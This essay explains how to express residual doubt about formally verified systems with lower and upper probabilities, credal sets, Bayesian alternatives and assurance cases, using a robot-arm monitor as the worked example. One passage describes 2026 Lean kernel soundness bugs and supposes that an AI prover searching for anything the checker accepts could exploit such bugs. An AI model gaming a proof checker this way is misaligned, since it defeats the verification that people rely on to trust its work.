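# Imprecise Probabilities and Credal Sets for the Doubt That Remains in Verified Systems

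## What can still be wrong after a proof, and how probability bounds express it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated specification. Engineers describe the system in a logical language, write down the property they want, and construct the proof. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, check every step. The result holds for all inputs, including edge cases that nobody thought to test (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

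Residual doubt is the uncertainty about real-world safety that remains after people have accepted the proof. Most people who work with verified systems accept that some doubt remains, but they disagree about how to state it. An assessor could give one subjective probability that the system will do harm, describe a level of confidence in words, or give a lower and an upper probability without choosing a number between them.

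Ten AI agents recently wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, and proved it correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of its main theorems, that compressing any input smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. No amount of testing could establish that. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so a user needs more from a compressor than the theorem guarantees (lean-zip has further theorems about the format). The theorem is also about functions as Lean defines them, which differ from a running program that reads a file from a disk.

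The blog's author then had an AI agent fuzz the program, feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory fault in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proof. One was in the unverified parser for ZIP archive headers, where a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the process run out of memory and crash. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every compiled Lean program.

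### What a proof leaves open

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, lists such gaps in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). He considers wrong requirements the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and cites aircraft accident reports. He then sets them aside because a small safety monitor takes its requirements straight from the assurance case (the structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe), so a mistake there discredits far more than the software. This exclusion is reasonable when rating verification, but an assessment of whether people will get hurt has to include wrong requirements.

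The formal specification may also be wrong even when the requirements are right. If its axioms contradict each other, every statement follows from them and the proof is worthless. Exhibiting a mathematical structure that satisfies all the axioms at once rules this out. More often, a specification is consistent but does not mean what its writers think it means, which Rushby ranks as the leading concern. Researchers who ran mechanical analysis on a number of specifications in the notation Z, some of them from industry, found flaws in most of them. Rushby recommends trying to prove things that ought to follow from a specification and looking for counterexamples to things that ought not to. Specification error here covers both wrong requirements and wrong formalisation, since in either case the formal statement proved is not the property that people needed.

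A verification of any physical system also makes assumptions about sensors, actuators, the surroundings and the people who operate it. Model error is any difference between those assumptions and reality that matters to the proof. The system that runs may also differ from the one that was verified. Rushby places the usual gap between the most detailed design that anyone analysed and the code that the machine executes. A hand translation may introduce a fault, or a square root that is exact in the mathematics may have finite precision on the chip. Engineers can narrow this gap. For the seL4 operating-system kernel, a separate tool proves that the compiled binary behaves as the kernel's proof assumes the C code behaves.

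The last thing that can be wrong is the proof checker, which may accept a false theorem. Rushby thought this the smallest worry. He wrote in 2009 that all the major systems had had flaws, but that to his knowledge no false result had escaped into wider use. Two bugs reported in 2026 cast some doubt on that ranking. On July 22, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) recorded a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking. Patrick Hulin had discovered it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reported a worse bug, which worked even against the software that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker called nanoda did not share that bug, but Ramana Kumar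 showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* notes that nanoda's bug had been fixed only a week before Lean's was reported. A second checker therefore helps, provided that both are up to date.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains a short "proof" of the theorem that appeared in September. Lean's logical definition of a string-slicing function returned an empty string for a slice at an extremely large position, while the compiled code returned the entire string. Using both results in one proof gives a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The proof relied on running compiled code, which adds the compiler to what a reader must trust. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean lists the extra axiom on request.

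All of these were demonstrations, and Lean's developers fixed the bugs quickly. Rushby's claim that no false theorem had done damage in the world may well still be true. But his ranking suits proofs whose authors make honest mistakes. An AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept could be much more likely to find a bug in the checker.

Such systems are making proofs easier to produce. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how to translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and use AI provers to help produce machine-checked correctness proofs. The translated code that is verified can differ from the code that is deployed. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. Nobody will read all of that, so people will read the statement of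 the theorem and the definitions it uses, and rely on the checker for the rest.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann makes the general point that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit specifications, and run-time monitors that check whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model. It also aims to verify systems against imprecise probabilistic models. If Ammann is right, easier proof removes most other doubt but leaves doubt about specifications and models unchanged, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about them.

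### Chance, ignorance and sets of probabilities

Suppose developers have formally verified a monitor that watches a factory robot arm and cuts the power when a person comes within reach. Two kinds of uncertainty remain. It is a matter of chance whether someone will step forward while dust covers a sensor. The stopping distance in the specification, however, is already either right or wrong, and the developers don't know which.

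Rushby distinguishes uncertainty in the world (aleatory) from uncertainty about the world (epistemic). In his example, nobody can predict the next toss of a coin even if its bias is known exactly, but doubt about the bias shrinks as the tosses accumulate. Software involves both kinds. A fault causes a failure whenever circumstances activate it, so the only aleatory uncertainty is in how often those circumstances arise. Uncertainty about whether the fault exists is epistemic.

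A probability distribution is the obvious way to represent chance, and there are often data from which to estimate one. The usual way to represent ignorance is with a distribution that looks neutral, generally one that treats all values in a range as equally likely, but this adds information that nobody had. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, a chapter on the validation of computer models, explains that a distribution that is uniform for one quantity may not be uniform for related ones. Suppose an assessor knows only that a person takes between one and two seconds to cross the last metre in front of the robot. If all times in that range are equally likely, the probability that the person moves faster than 0.75 metres per second is one third. If the same knowledge is expressed as a speed between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, with all speeds equally likely, the probability is one half,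 even though the assessor has learned nothing new.

The alternative that Bradley sets out is to use a set of distributions. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that together represent a state of belief. (Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member.) The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest; strictly, the infimum and the supremum:

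lower P(X) = inf { p(X) : p in the set }

upper P(X) = sup { p(X) : p in the set }

Lower and upper probabilities carry the same information, because the upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that it fails to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has probability one third. Blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability two thirds, and so does yellow. In every member of the credal set, the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to two thirds, but a list of intervals leaves out this constraint. The extreme case is the vacuous interval, from 0 to 1, which gives no information about how probable an event is.

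Several more familiar objects, such as confidence intervals, look like a pair of probability bounds but behave differently. A confidence interval comes from repeated sampling. If 1,000 randomly chosen demands on the monitor produce no failure, the standard 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of failure per demand is about 0.003. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true chance were any higher than that limit, 1,000 demands would produce no failure less than 5% of the time. There is no comparable series of trials for deciding whether a particular specification is right.

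A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share, say 95%, of a single Bayesian distribution. Behind it stands one distribution with one mean, and the width of the interval only describes its spread. An assessor can also put a distribution over the unknown probability itself, and at first sight that looks like an honest way to be unsure of a number. But for a single event it collapses. If F is the distribution over the unknown probability p, the probability of the event is the average

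P(event) = ∫ p dF(p)

and nothing else about F makes any difference. Someone who spreads belief evenly between 0 and 0.02 must bet on the event exactly like someone who flatly says 0.01. Rushby uses this to simplify his own calculation: where an assessor's beliefs about two unknown quantities are independent, only their means survive, and he multiplies them. A credal set has no weights over its members, so it has no mean to collapse to. Its defenders count that as the point of the device, and its critics as the defect.

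### The bound from total probability

Call the verification adequate if the specification and the model fit the deployment. The law of total probability then splits the probability of harm in two:

P(harm) = P(harm | adequate) × P(adequate) + P(harm | inadequate) × P(inadequate)

The proof bears only on P(harm | adequate). The other quantities have to come from somewhere else.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg 2008, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010) showed what the law of total probability implies for safety arguments. It examines scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to catastrophes, and argues that a reported figure of one in a billion is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand.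 The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The paper also covers the case closest to a formal proof, where an argument concludes that disaster is impossible. The overall probability is then the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw.

Extra uncertainty can either lower or raise a middling probability estimate. But when the argument's own figure is close to zero, as it is for a verified system, there is almost no room below it, so practically any value of the other term raises the total.

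The word "adequate" is theirs too, and they chose it over "correct" with care. Newtonian mechanics is incorrect and still adequate for a great many purposes, because it predicts the relevant features at the required precision. They go on to split soundness into parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. The designers understood the physics well enough and knew what was at stake. In this formula, machine checking pushes the last factor close to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, which expresses Ammann's point in symbols.

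Statisticians had reached a similar construction by another road. In robust statistics one takes a base distribution P₀ that is probably about right and allows for a share ε of something else entirely:

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where Q may be any distribution

This is the ε-contamination class. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) traces the motive to Huber and Ronchetti, who showed that small disturbances of an assumed model can change the conclusions a great deal, and adds that Wasserman and Kadane proved the class to be a credal set. The bounds, as Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, give them, are very simple. An event to which the base model gives probability P₀(X) has lower probability (1 − ε)P₀(X), when Q gives it no probability at all, and upper probability (1 − ε)P₀(X) + ε, when Q makes it certain. (The impossible event and the certain event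 are exceptions and keep their values of 0 and 1.)

If P₀ is the verified model and ε is the probability that it is inadequate, these are the total-probability bounds with nothing assumed about harm in the inadequate case. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) similarly describes ε as the perceived error in the base distribution. In the version it credits to Berger and Berliner in 1986, Q comes from a chosen class of contaminants, which need not include every distribution. An assessor who can rule out the more extreme ways the model could be wrong may shrink this class, which narrows the bounds.

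### The emergency-stop monitor worked through

Suppose the operator of the robot arm accepts a probability of harm of at most 0.005 over the period of use. The proof covers a model in which sensors fail at random, and it shows that the probability of harm is at most 0.000001 if the verification is adequate. After reviewing the specification, the assessors put the probability that the verification is adequate between 0.98 and 0.999. An invalid proof counts as inadequate verification here, so the calculation doesn't need a separate term for it. These figures are made up for the example, but they are not unreasonable. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and they treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

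Write c for the largest probability of harm that the assessors think possible if the verification is inadequate. The total rises with each of the two conditional probabilities of harm, so the worst case takes both at their maximum. As long as c exceeds 0.000001 it also takes adequacy at its minimum, because weight moved to the inadequate case then makes things worse. Hence

upper P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.98 + c × 0.02

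If the assessors know nothing about harm in the inadequate case, c is 1 and the upper bound is 0.02000098. If they can defend a cap of 0.1, the bound drops to 0.00200098. A colleague who prefers single probabilities, and assigns 0.99 to adequacy and 0.1 to harm in the inadequate case, gets 0.00100099.

| What the assessor asserts | Probability of harm | Target of 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy 0.98 to 0.999, nothing about harm if inadequate | 0 to about 0.02 | Undecided |
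| Adequacy 0.98 to 0.999, harm if inadequate at most 0.1 | 0 to about 0.002 | Met |
| Adequacy 0.99, harm if inadequate 0.1 | About 0.001 | Met |

Every lower bound is 0, because the proof only limits how probable harm can be at most, and a monitor with a mistaken specification may run for its whole working life without the mistake causing harm. Raising the lower bound would take evidence of danger, such as a record of accidents with similar monitors. Only the upper bound is therefore informative. The figure of 0.999 does not affect it, since the worst case uses only 0.98. Strengthening the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would not change any entry in the table either.

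The upper bound equals the target of 0.005 when the cap c is about 0.25. An assessor can therefore meet the target by showing that an inadequately verified monitor would lead to harm less than a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the assessor has to raise the minimum adequacy to about 0.995. When Rushby works with the probability of imperfection (the probability that a system could ever fail in its intended use), he makes the most cautious choice by assuming that imperfect software always fails, which amounts to setting c at 1.

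The probability of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument is also the hardest number to find evidence for. Ord and colleagues faced this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which is a generous assumption, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake this probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, but conceded that hardly anyone has much idea what the right value is.

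Experience does suggest that flawed arguments are often harmless. An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, ran for five years on a safety report with a real gap before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed it, and their repaired argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Rushby mentions that other people found flaws in some of his specifications, but none of the flaws invalidated a theorem he had claimed. On the definition above, though, a flaw that makes no difference to the purpose leaves the verification adequate, so Rushby's harmless flaws are a reason to raise the probability of adequacy. An assessor who has used them for that can't also use them to lower the cap.

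A defensible cap has to rest on something outside the proof. The robot might move too slowly to injure anyone badly, it might stand behind a fence, or there might be records of how often similar robots hurt people without a monitor. Those records may understate the risk, because people who trust a monitor may step closer than they otherwise would.

Four ways of handling such a case are in serious use. An assessor can give a single probability, like the colleague who says 0.001. An assessor can also state confidence in words and either rebut each doubt or leave it unresolved. Advocates of this approach disagree with those who would replace it with belief functions, which assign support to sets of possibilities. A third method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the few beliefs that an assessor is prepared to defend and derives the worst result compatible with them. The most thorough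 method is to build credal sets into the model and carry them through every step of the calculation. All four raise the same questions about whether bounds are more honest than a single number or merely vaguer, and whether people can use them to make decisions.

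## The case for a single probability

The colleague who gave 0.99 for adequacy and 0.1 for harm ended up with one number, about 0.001. On the precise Bayesian view, a rational assessor should handle every kind of doubt like this, including doubt about whether a specification is right. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who rejected the view, stated it clearly in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985): in any given deliberation, a rational agent has a single probability function and uses it to compute expected utilities. (An expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes.)

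The number describes the assessor's information. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found this school, denied that probabilities exist in the outside world. They still aren't arbitrary, because, as Dawid (2018) explains in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, de Finetti expected people's probabilities to take full account of what they know. Someone who says 0.99 without reading the specification has assessed the probability badly, even though nobody can look up the right answer.

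### The betting argument

The best-known argument for probabilities, which goes back to de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, treats a degree of belief as a price. Suppose an assessor thinks $99 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the monitor's verification is adequate, and $2 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is inadequate. A bettor can sell the assessor both tickets for $101. Exactly one pays out, so the assessor loses $1 either way. If the prices were $97 and $2, the bettor could buy both tickets from the assessor for $99 and collect $100. The assessor avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to $100, so the two probabilities must add up to 1.

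The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if someone's betting prices break any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices that obey the axioms never allow such a set, provided the kinds of bets are suitably restricted. The argument may survive the objection that an assessor can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bettor, because Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency.

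A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the assessor has one price for each ticket and will trade in either direction at that price. Someone who puts the probability of adequacy between 0.98 and 0.999 would pay at most $98 for the first ticket and sell it for no less than $99.90. The matching prices for the other ticket are 10 cents and $2. A bettor who sells this person both tickets gets at most $98.10 and has to pay out $100. A bettor who buys both pays at least $101.90 and collects $100. Since the assessor doesn't lose money on either trade, the argument shows how single prices have to fit together, but it doesn't show that a rational person needs them.

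Defenders of precision can answer that an operator isn't free to refuse a bet, because the robot either runs or stands idle, and each choice is a bet on the monitor. This is a good point about decisions, but running the robot reveals only that the operator's probability of harm is below some threshold, not a precise value such as 0.00100099. The philosopher Adam Elga has a separate argument directly against people with two prices.

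### Vagueness as measurement error

Engineers often can't say whether they mean a probability of 0.98 or 0.99. In *Probability is perfect, but we can't elicit it perfectly*, the statisticians O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. On this view, an expert's vagueness is a kind of measurement error, like a kitchen scale that wobbles between 98 and 99 grams even though the flour on it has a definite weight.

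O'Hagan and Oakley's paper responded to a set of challenge problems from a 2002 workshop in Albuquerque about how to express experts' uncertainty and carry it through a calculation. They thought the problems were unlike anything one could realistically get from experts. They worked through some of them anyway, using a Bayesian method that treats the imprecision in what experts say as one more uncertain quantity with its own probability distribution.

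Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) take a similar view in *Rejoinder*, after studying the reliability of aerospace, rail and naval systems. They remained unconvinced that non-probabilistic representations of uncertainty were useful. Most of the examples they had seen in favour of such methods suffered from an unclear problem, and they feared that theoreticians would use the methods to avoid hard questions about modelling. People can use intervals to avoid such questions too. An assessor who writes "adequacy between 0.9 and 1" may not have asked how the robot's stopping distance changes when it carries a heavy load. But Bedford and his co-authors were more favourable to interval probabilities than to the other alternatives, and thought they might be really useful for bounding the probability of undesirable events, which is what a safety assessor wants to do.

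### From a proof to a probability of failure

Regulators often want a failure probability too low for testing to confirm. Rushby explains where the aircraft requirement of one failure in a billion hours comes from. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about ten million hours. If each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none of these is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour. Random testing can support claims down to about one in 10,000. Rushby cites an estimate that testing for one in a billion could take 114,000 years.

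The guidelines for aircraft software call for evidence of correctness. The version Rushby discusses, DO-178B, lists 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major" and 65 for software whose failure would be "hazardous". The tolerable failure probability is roughly one in 100,000 for the first category and one in ten million for the second, and it is hard to see why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable.

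Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, suggested that the extra work makes it more likely that the software has no faults at all. Software is perfect in this sense if it will never fail, however long people use it. Perfection differs from correctness, which is relative to stated requirements that may be wrong. One can think of the probability of imperfection as a frequency, namely the share of programs with a fault that matters among all those that similar teams might have written for the same problem using similar methods.

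The law of total probability connects this to failure:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software doesn't fail, so the first product is zero. P(fails | imperfect) can't be more than 1. Hence

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails when next called upon, is at most the probability of imperfection. The same bound applies to the chance of failure over any number of demands. Software whose probability of imperfection is 0.0001 has at most a 0.0001 chance of ever failing, whereas software with a pfd of 0.0001 will almost certainly fail at some point in a million independent demands. This makes a proof more valuable than a good test record, if the estimated probability of imperfection is right.

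Rushby ranks what can go wrong in a formal verification and gives each source of error a rough probability. For an overall target of 0.0001, he would allot about 0.00001 to the proof tools and divide the rest between wrong formal statements and incomplete analysis. He believes careful assessors could justify about 0.0001 for the formal statements, about the same for incomplete analysis, and 0.00001 or less for the tools.

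Those figures add up to 0.00021, about twice his target, though he probably meant them only as orders of magnitude. More seriously, his ranking rests on personal experience. He also leaves wrong requirements out of the total, even though his definition of perfection covers them. The Lean bugs of 2026 make 0.00001 look optimistic for proofs by AI systems.

### Two channels

The probability of imperfection is most useful when a system has a backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The system's main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would believe a claim that it was faultless. The requirement for that channel was a pfd no worse than 0.001. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel can shut down the reactor.

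Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would be a mistake, because some demands are harder than others. If one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels with a pfd of 0.001 each will usually fail together more often than once in a million demands.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. In the factory, channel A could be the robot's ordinary control software, which is also supposed to stop the arm when someone approaches, and channel B the verified monitor. Call A's pfd pA and B's probability of imperfection pB, and suppose for now that both numbers are known. The system is safe whenever A works or B is perfect, so only one case can contribute to failure:

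P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails, B imperfect) × P(A fails, B imperfect)

They assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which sets the first factor to 1. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect) = pA × pB

The last step replaces P(A fails | B imperfect) with pA. This is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that this particular demand is a hard one. If pA = 0.001 and the monitor, B, has a 99% probability of being perfect (pB = 0.01), the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 0.00001, a hundred times lower than for A alone.

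In reality nobody knows pA and pB, and an assessor's beliefs about them may well be connected. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of assessors who see A fail in testing and start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements. That would lower their opinion of B as well. Suppose an assessor thinks as follows (the figures are invented):

| Did the developers understand the requirements? | Probability | pA | pB |
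| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.055 |

The average of pA is 0.001 and the average of pB is 0.01, the same as before. But the assessor's bound on system failure is the average of the products:

0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 × 0.055 = 0.0000325

This is more than three times the product of the averages. The theorem holds within each row of the table, where the only uncertainty is due to chance, and the dependence comes from not knowing which row is true.

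Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for beliefs to be connected like this is worry about faults common to both channels, such as misunderstood requirements. So they set aside a probability C for such faults and assume that any of them would make the system fail for certain:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are the averages of the assessor's remaining beliefs about the two channels. They suggest 0.00001 for C, which is also the limit recommended in British civil nuclear work for claims about common-cause faults. With 0.001 and 0.01 for the channels, the total is about 0.00002. This allowance would be too small for the assessor in the table, whose connected beliefs add 0.0000225 on their own. (Conservative Bayesian methods can instead take the worst case over possible connections.)

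C also limits what a better proof can achieve. If both channels improve to 0.0001, their product is one in 100 million, but the total can't fall below one in 100,000. C includes the wrong requirements that Rushby left out of his budget for verification, and they account for most of the total.

The method gives a regulator one number, and anyone can question each step that led to it. But Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. They call anything from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible, a hundredfold range for the quantity that a formal proof is supposed to determine, and use 0.01 to be safe.

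### Uncertainty about the probability

A Bayesian can use a distribution over the unknown chance of failure to express a difference that a single number seems to hide. One assessor may say 0.01 after watching thousands of demands on similar monitors, and another may say 0.01 as a guess. Suppose the first is sure the monitor fails on 1% of demands. The second thinks it probably fails on 0.1% of them, but gives a probability of 0.1 to a design fault that would make it fail on 9.1%. Both distributions have a mean of 0.01.

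Since only the mean counts for a single event, the two assessors should act alike in one decision about one demand. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper that dates from the 1980s, gives a short proof for decisions in general. Let w(i) be the weight on the i-th candidate distribution p(i), and let U(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the state of the world is s. The expected utility of a is then

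Σᵢ w(i) × Σₛ p(i)(s) × U(a, s) = Σₛ ( Σᵢ w(i) × p(i)(s) ) × U(a, s)

The derivation changes only the order of summation, and the bracketed term on the right is the mean probability of state s. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, because an ordinary joint distribution can always replace them.

The spread does matter once evidence arrives. If p is the unknown chance of failure, the probability of a second failure after seeing one is

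P(second failure | first failure) = mean of p² / mean of p = mean + variance / mean

The sure assessor has zero variance, so their probability stays at 0.01, while the unsure assessor's rises to about 0.083. After 100 demands without a failure, the unsure assessor's probability falls to about 0.001, and the sure assessor's is still 0.01. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, makes the same point about nuclear power, where the failure of one plant in a group can significantly raise the probability that another will fail.

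Howard also shows that the probabilities for several trials depend on more than the mean. Suppose a company installs the same monitor at two sites. The probability that both fail on their next demand is 0.0001 for the sure assessor and about 0.0008 for the unsure one, because a design fault would affect both monitors. A company that could survive one accident but not two should therefore care about the spread even before it learns anything more. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) argues that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has zero value for a decision. That is right for one choice about one system when nobody can wait for more information, but many safety decisions involve repeated choices, several systems or the option to wait.

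*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical expert system that accepts vague probabilities from experts and converts them into imaginary samples. For example, a judgement about the monitor might count as one failure in 100 imaginary demands. Adding 100 real demands without a failure would lower the estimated failure rate to one in 200. A vaguer judgement would count as a smaller sample, so the real data would soon outweigh it.

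A specification is a harder case because it is right or wrong once, with no series of trials. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, another paper from the 1980s, builds on de Finetti to offer an answer. He compares an ordinary coin with one minted in a dishonest gambler's basement. Both have a 0.5 probability of heads, but people feel less sure about the gambler's coin because they can think of plausible facts, such as loading, that would change that probability. For Pearl, being unsure about a probability just means knowing of such contingencies. An ordinary causal model already contains them, so it needs no special notation for ignorance.

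The same approach works well for the monitor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the factory uses heavier tools than the specification assumed. The probability of adequacy is 0.8 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.99. An assessor who reasons this way knows to ask the factory about its tools before switching the robot on, while a colleague whose 0.99 would stay the same whatever the factory said has no reason to ask. The model records these different reasons for the same probability.

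Pearl reports de Finetti's objection to this, that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread around the same probability. If "the specification is right" counts as a contingency, the probability of adequacy varies between nearly 0 and 1. Pearl's remedy is to count only direct causes of the event and of the evidence at hand. This seems sensible for coins and tools, but two careful engineers could easily draw different causal models of how a specification goes wrong.

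There is also a regress, because someone who can't justify 0.99 probably can't justify the 5% and the 0.8 either. A flat distribution doesn't help because, as with the crossing times and speeds, it isn't neutral. A distribution over probabilities shows a lot about how the person holding it would learn, but it can't represent having no view about the weights.

### Sensitivity analysis

The strongest objection to a single probability is that the evidence gives no reason to put the chance that the monitor is adequately verified at 0.99 rather than 0.98. The assessors read the specification, tried to refute it and found nothing wrong, which fits either number equally well. Yet if an inadequately verified monitor has a 0.1 probability of causing harm, moving from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the overall probability of harm, from about 0.001 to about 0.002.

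A Bayesian can reply by doing the calculation with both numbers. When the target is 0.005, the monitor passes with either one, and would keep passing until the probability of adequacy fell to about 0.95, so there is no need to settle whether it is 0.98 or 0.99. When the target is 0.0015, the choice matters because the monitor passes at 0.99 and fails at 0.98. The assessors then know to focus on whether the probability of adequacy is above or below 0.985. This is a good answer to the complaint in most cases. It keeps the convenience of single numbers and shows which ones affect the decision.

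But an analyst who varies every input over its plausible range and reports the smallest and largest results has computed a lower and an upper probability. With adequacy from 0.98 to 0.999 and harm from 0 to 0.1, the answer runs from 0 to about 0.002, as it did with a credal set. Nau, in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, elicits lower and upper probabilities, attaches a confidence weight to each, and uses the result as a framework for sensitivity analysis. Some Bayesians also accept that their numbers are rough. Holmes (2019), in *On “Encouters with Imprecise Probabilities” by Jim Berger*, remarks that every probability statement is imprecise, and that he has never seen a coin he truly believed to be exactly fair.

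Levi's paper explains what still separates the two camps. He uses "imprecision" for a precise belief that is measured crudely, and "indeterminacy" for a belief that does not itself fix a single probability. Sensitivity analysis suits imprecision, because better questions would reveal a single number within the range. They would reveal no such number if the belief were indeterminate.

Some evidence counts against the idea that all vagueness is bad measurement. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2025) have developed a method that elicits probability intervals from people's choices rather than from what they say about themselves. If the method works well, an interval can be a fact about how somebody decides. That wouldn't show that deciding this way is rational, and O'Hagan and Oakley's claim is about what is logical.

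Indeterminacy seems the better description of doubt about specifications. An engineer who has never thought about the probability that a stopping distance is wrong has no exact value, such as 0.987, for someone to measure. A precise Bayesian can accept this and still insist that the engineer settle on a number, because the robot must either run or stand idle. With a target of 0.0015, the colleague who has settled on 0.99 will run the robot, perhaps after checking a little further. An assessor who stops at "0.98 to 0.999" can't decide from the probabilities alone and needs a further rule for choosing.

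## The case for stating confidence in words, and its dispute with belief functions

Some safety engineers would rather list what might be wrong with the monitor than give a probability that it is adequate. A figure of 0.99 doesn't show what to check. If someone worries that the robot takes longer to stop when it carries a heavy tool, these engineers want the assessors to write the worry down, look into it and record what they found.

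Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging assurance cases, is a well-developed version of this view. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby set it out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Rushby had earlier assigned a rough probability to each way a verification can go wrong. In the newer method, he and Bloomfield put logic and open argument first and make numbers optional.

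### Arguing about doubts one at a time

An assurance case in this method is a tree. Its top claim might be "the monitor keeps people safe from the arm". Subclaims support that claim, further subclaims support those, and the lowest ones rest on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are all true, the claim above them must be true. They argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a danger. Many steps also have a side-claim, a condition for the step to work. For example, when an argument goes through the hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

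In the tree, a formal proof is evidence for one claim near the bottom, that the monitor's code satisfies its specification. Other claims have to cover whether the specification describes what people need, whether the sensors behave as the model assumes, and whether the proof tools can be trusted. Keeping the claims separate stops readers from taking the proof as support for all of them.

The standard for accepting a case is indefeasibility. Assessors must have searched for objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. Doubts may remain, but the assessors must have identified them and judged that they don't matter.

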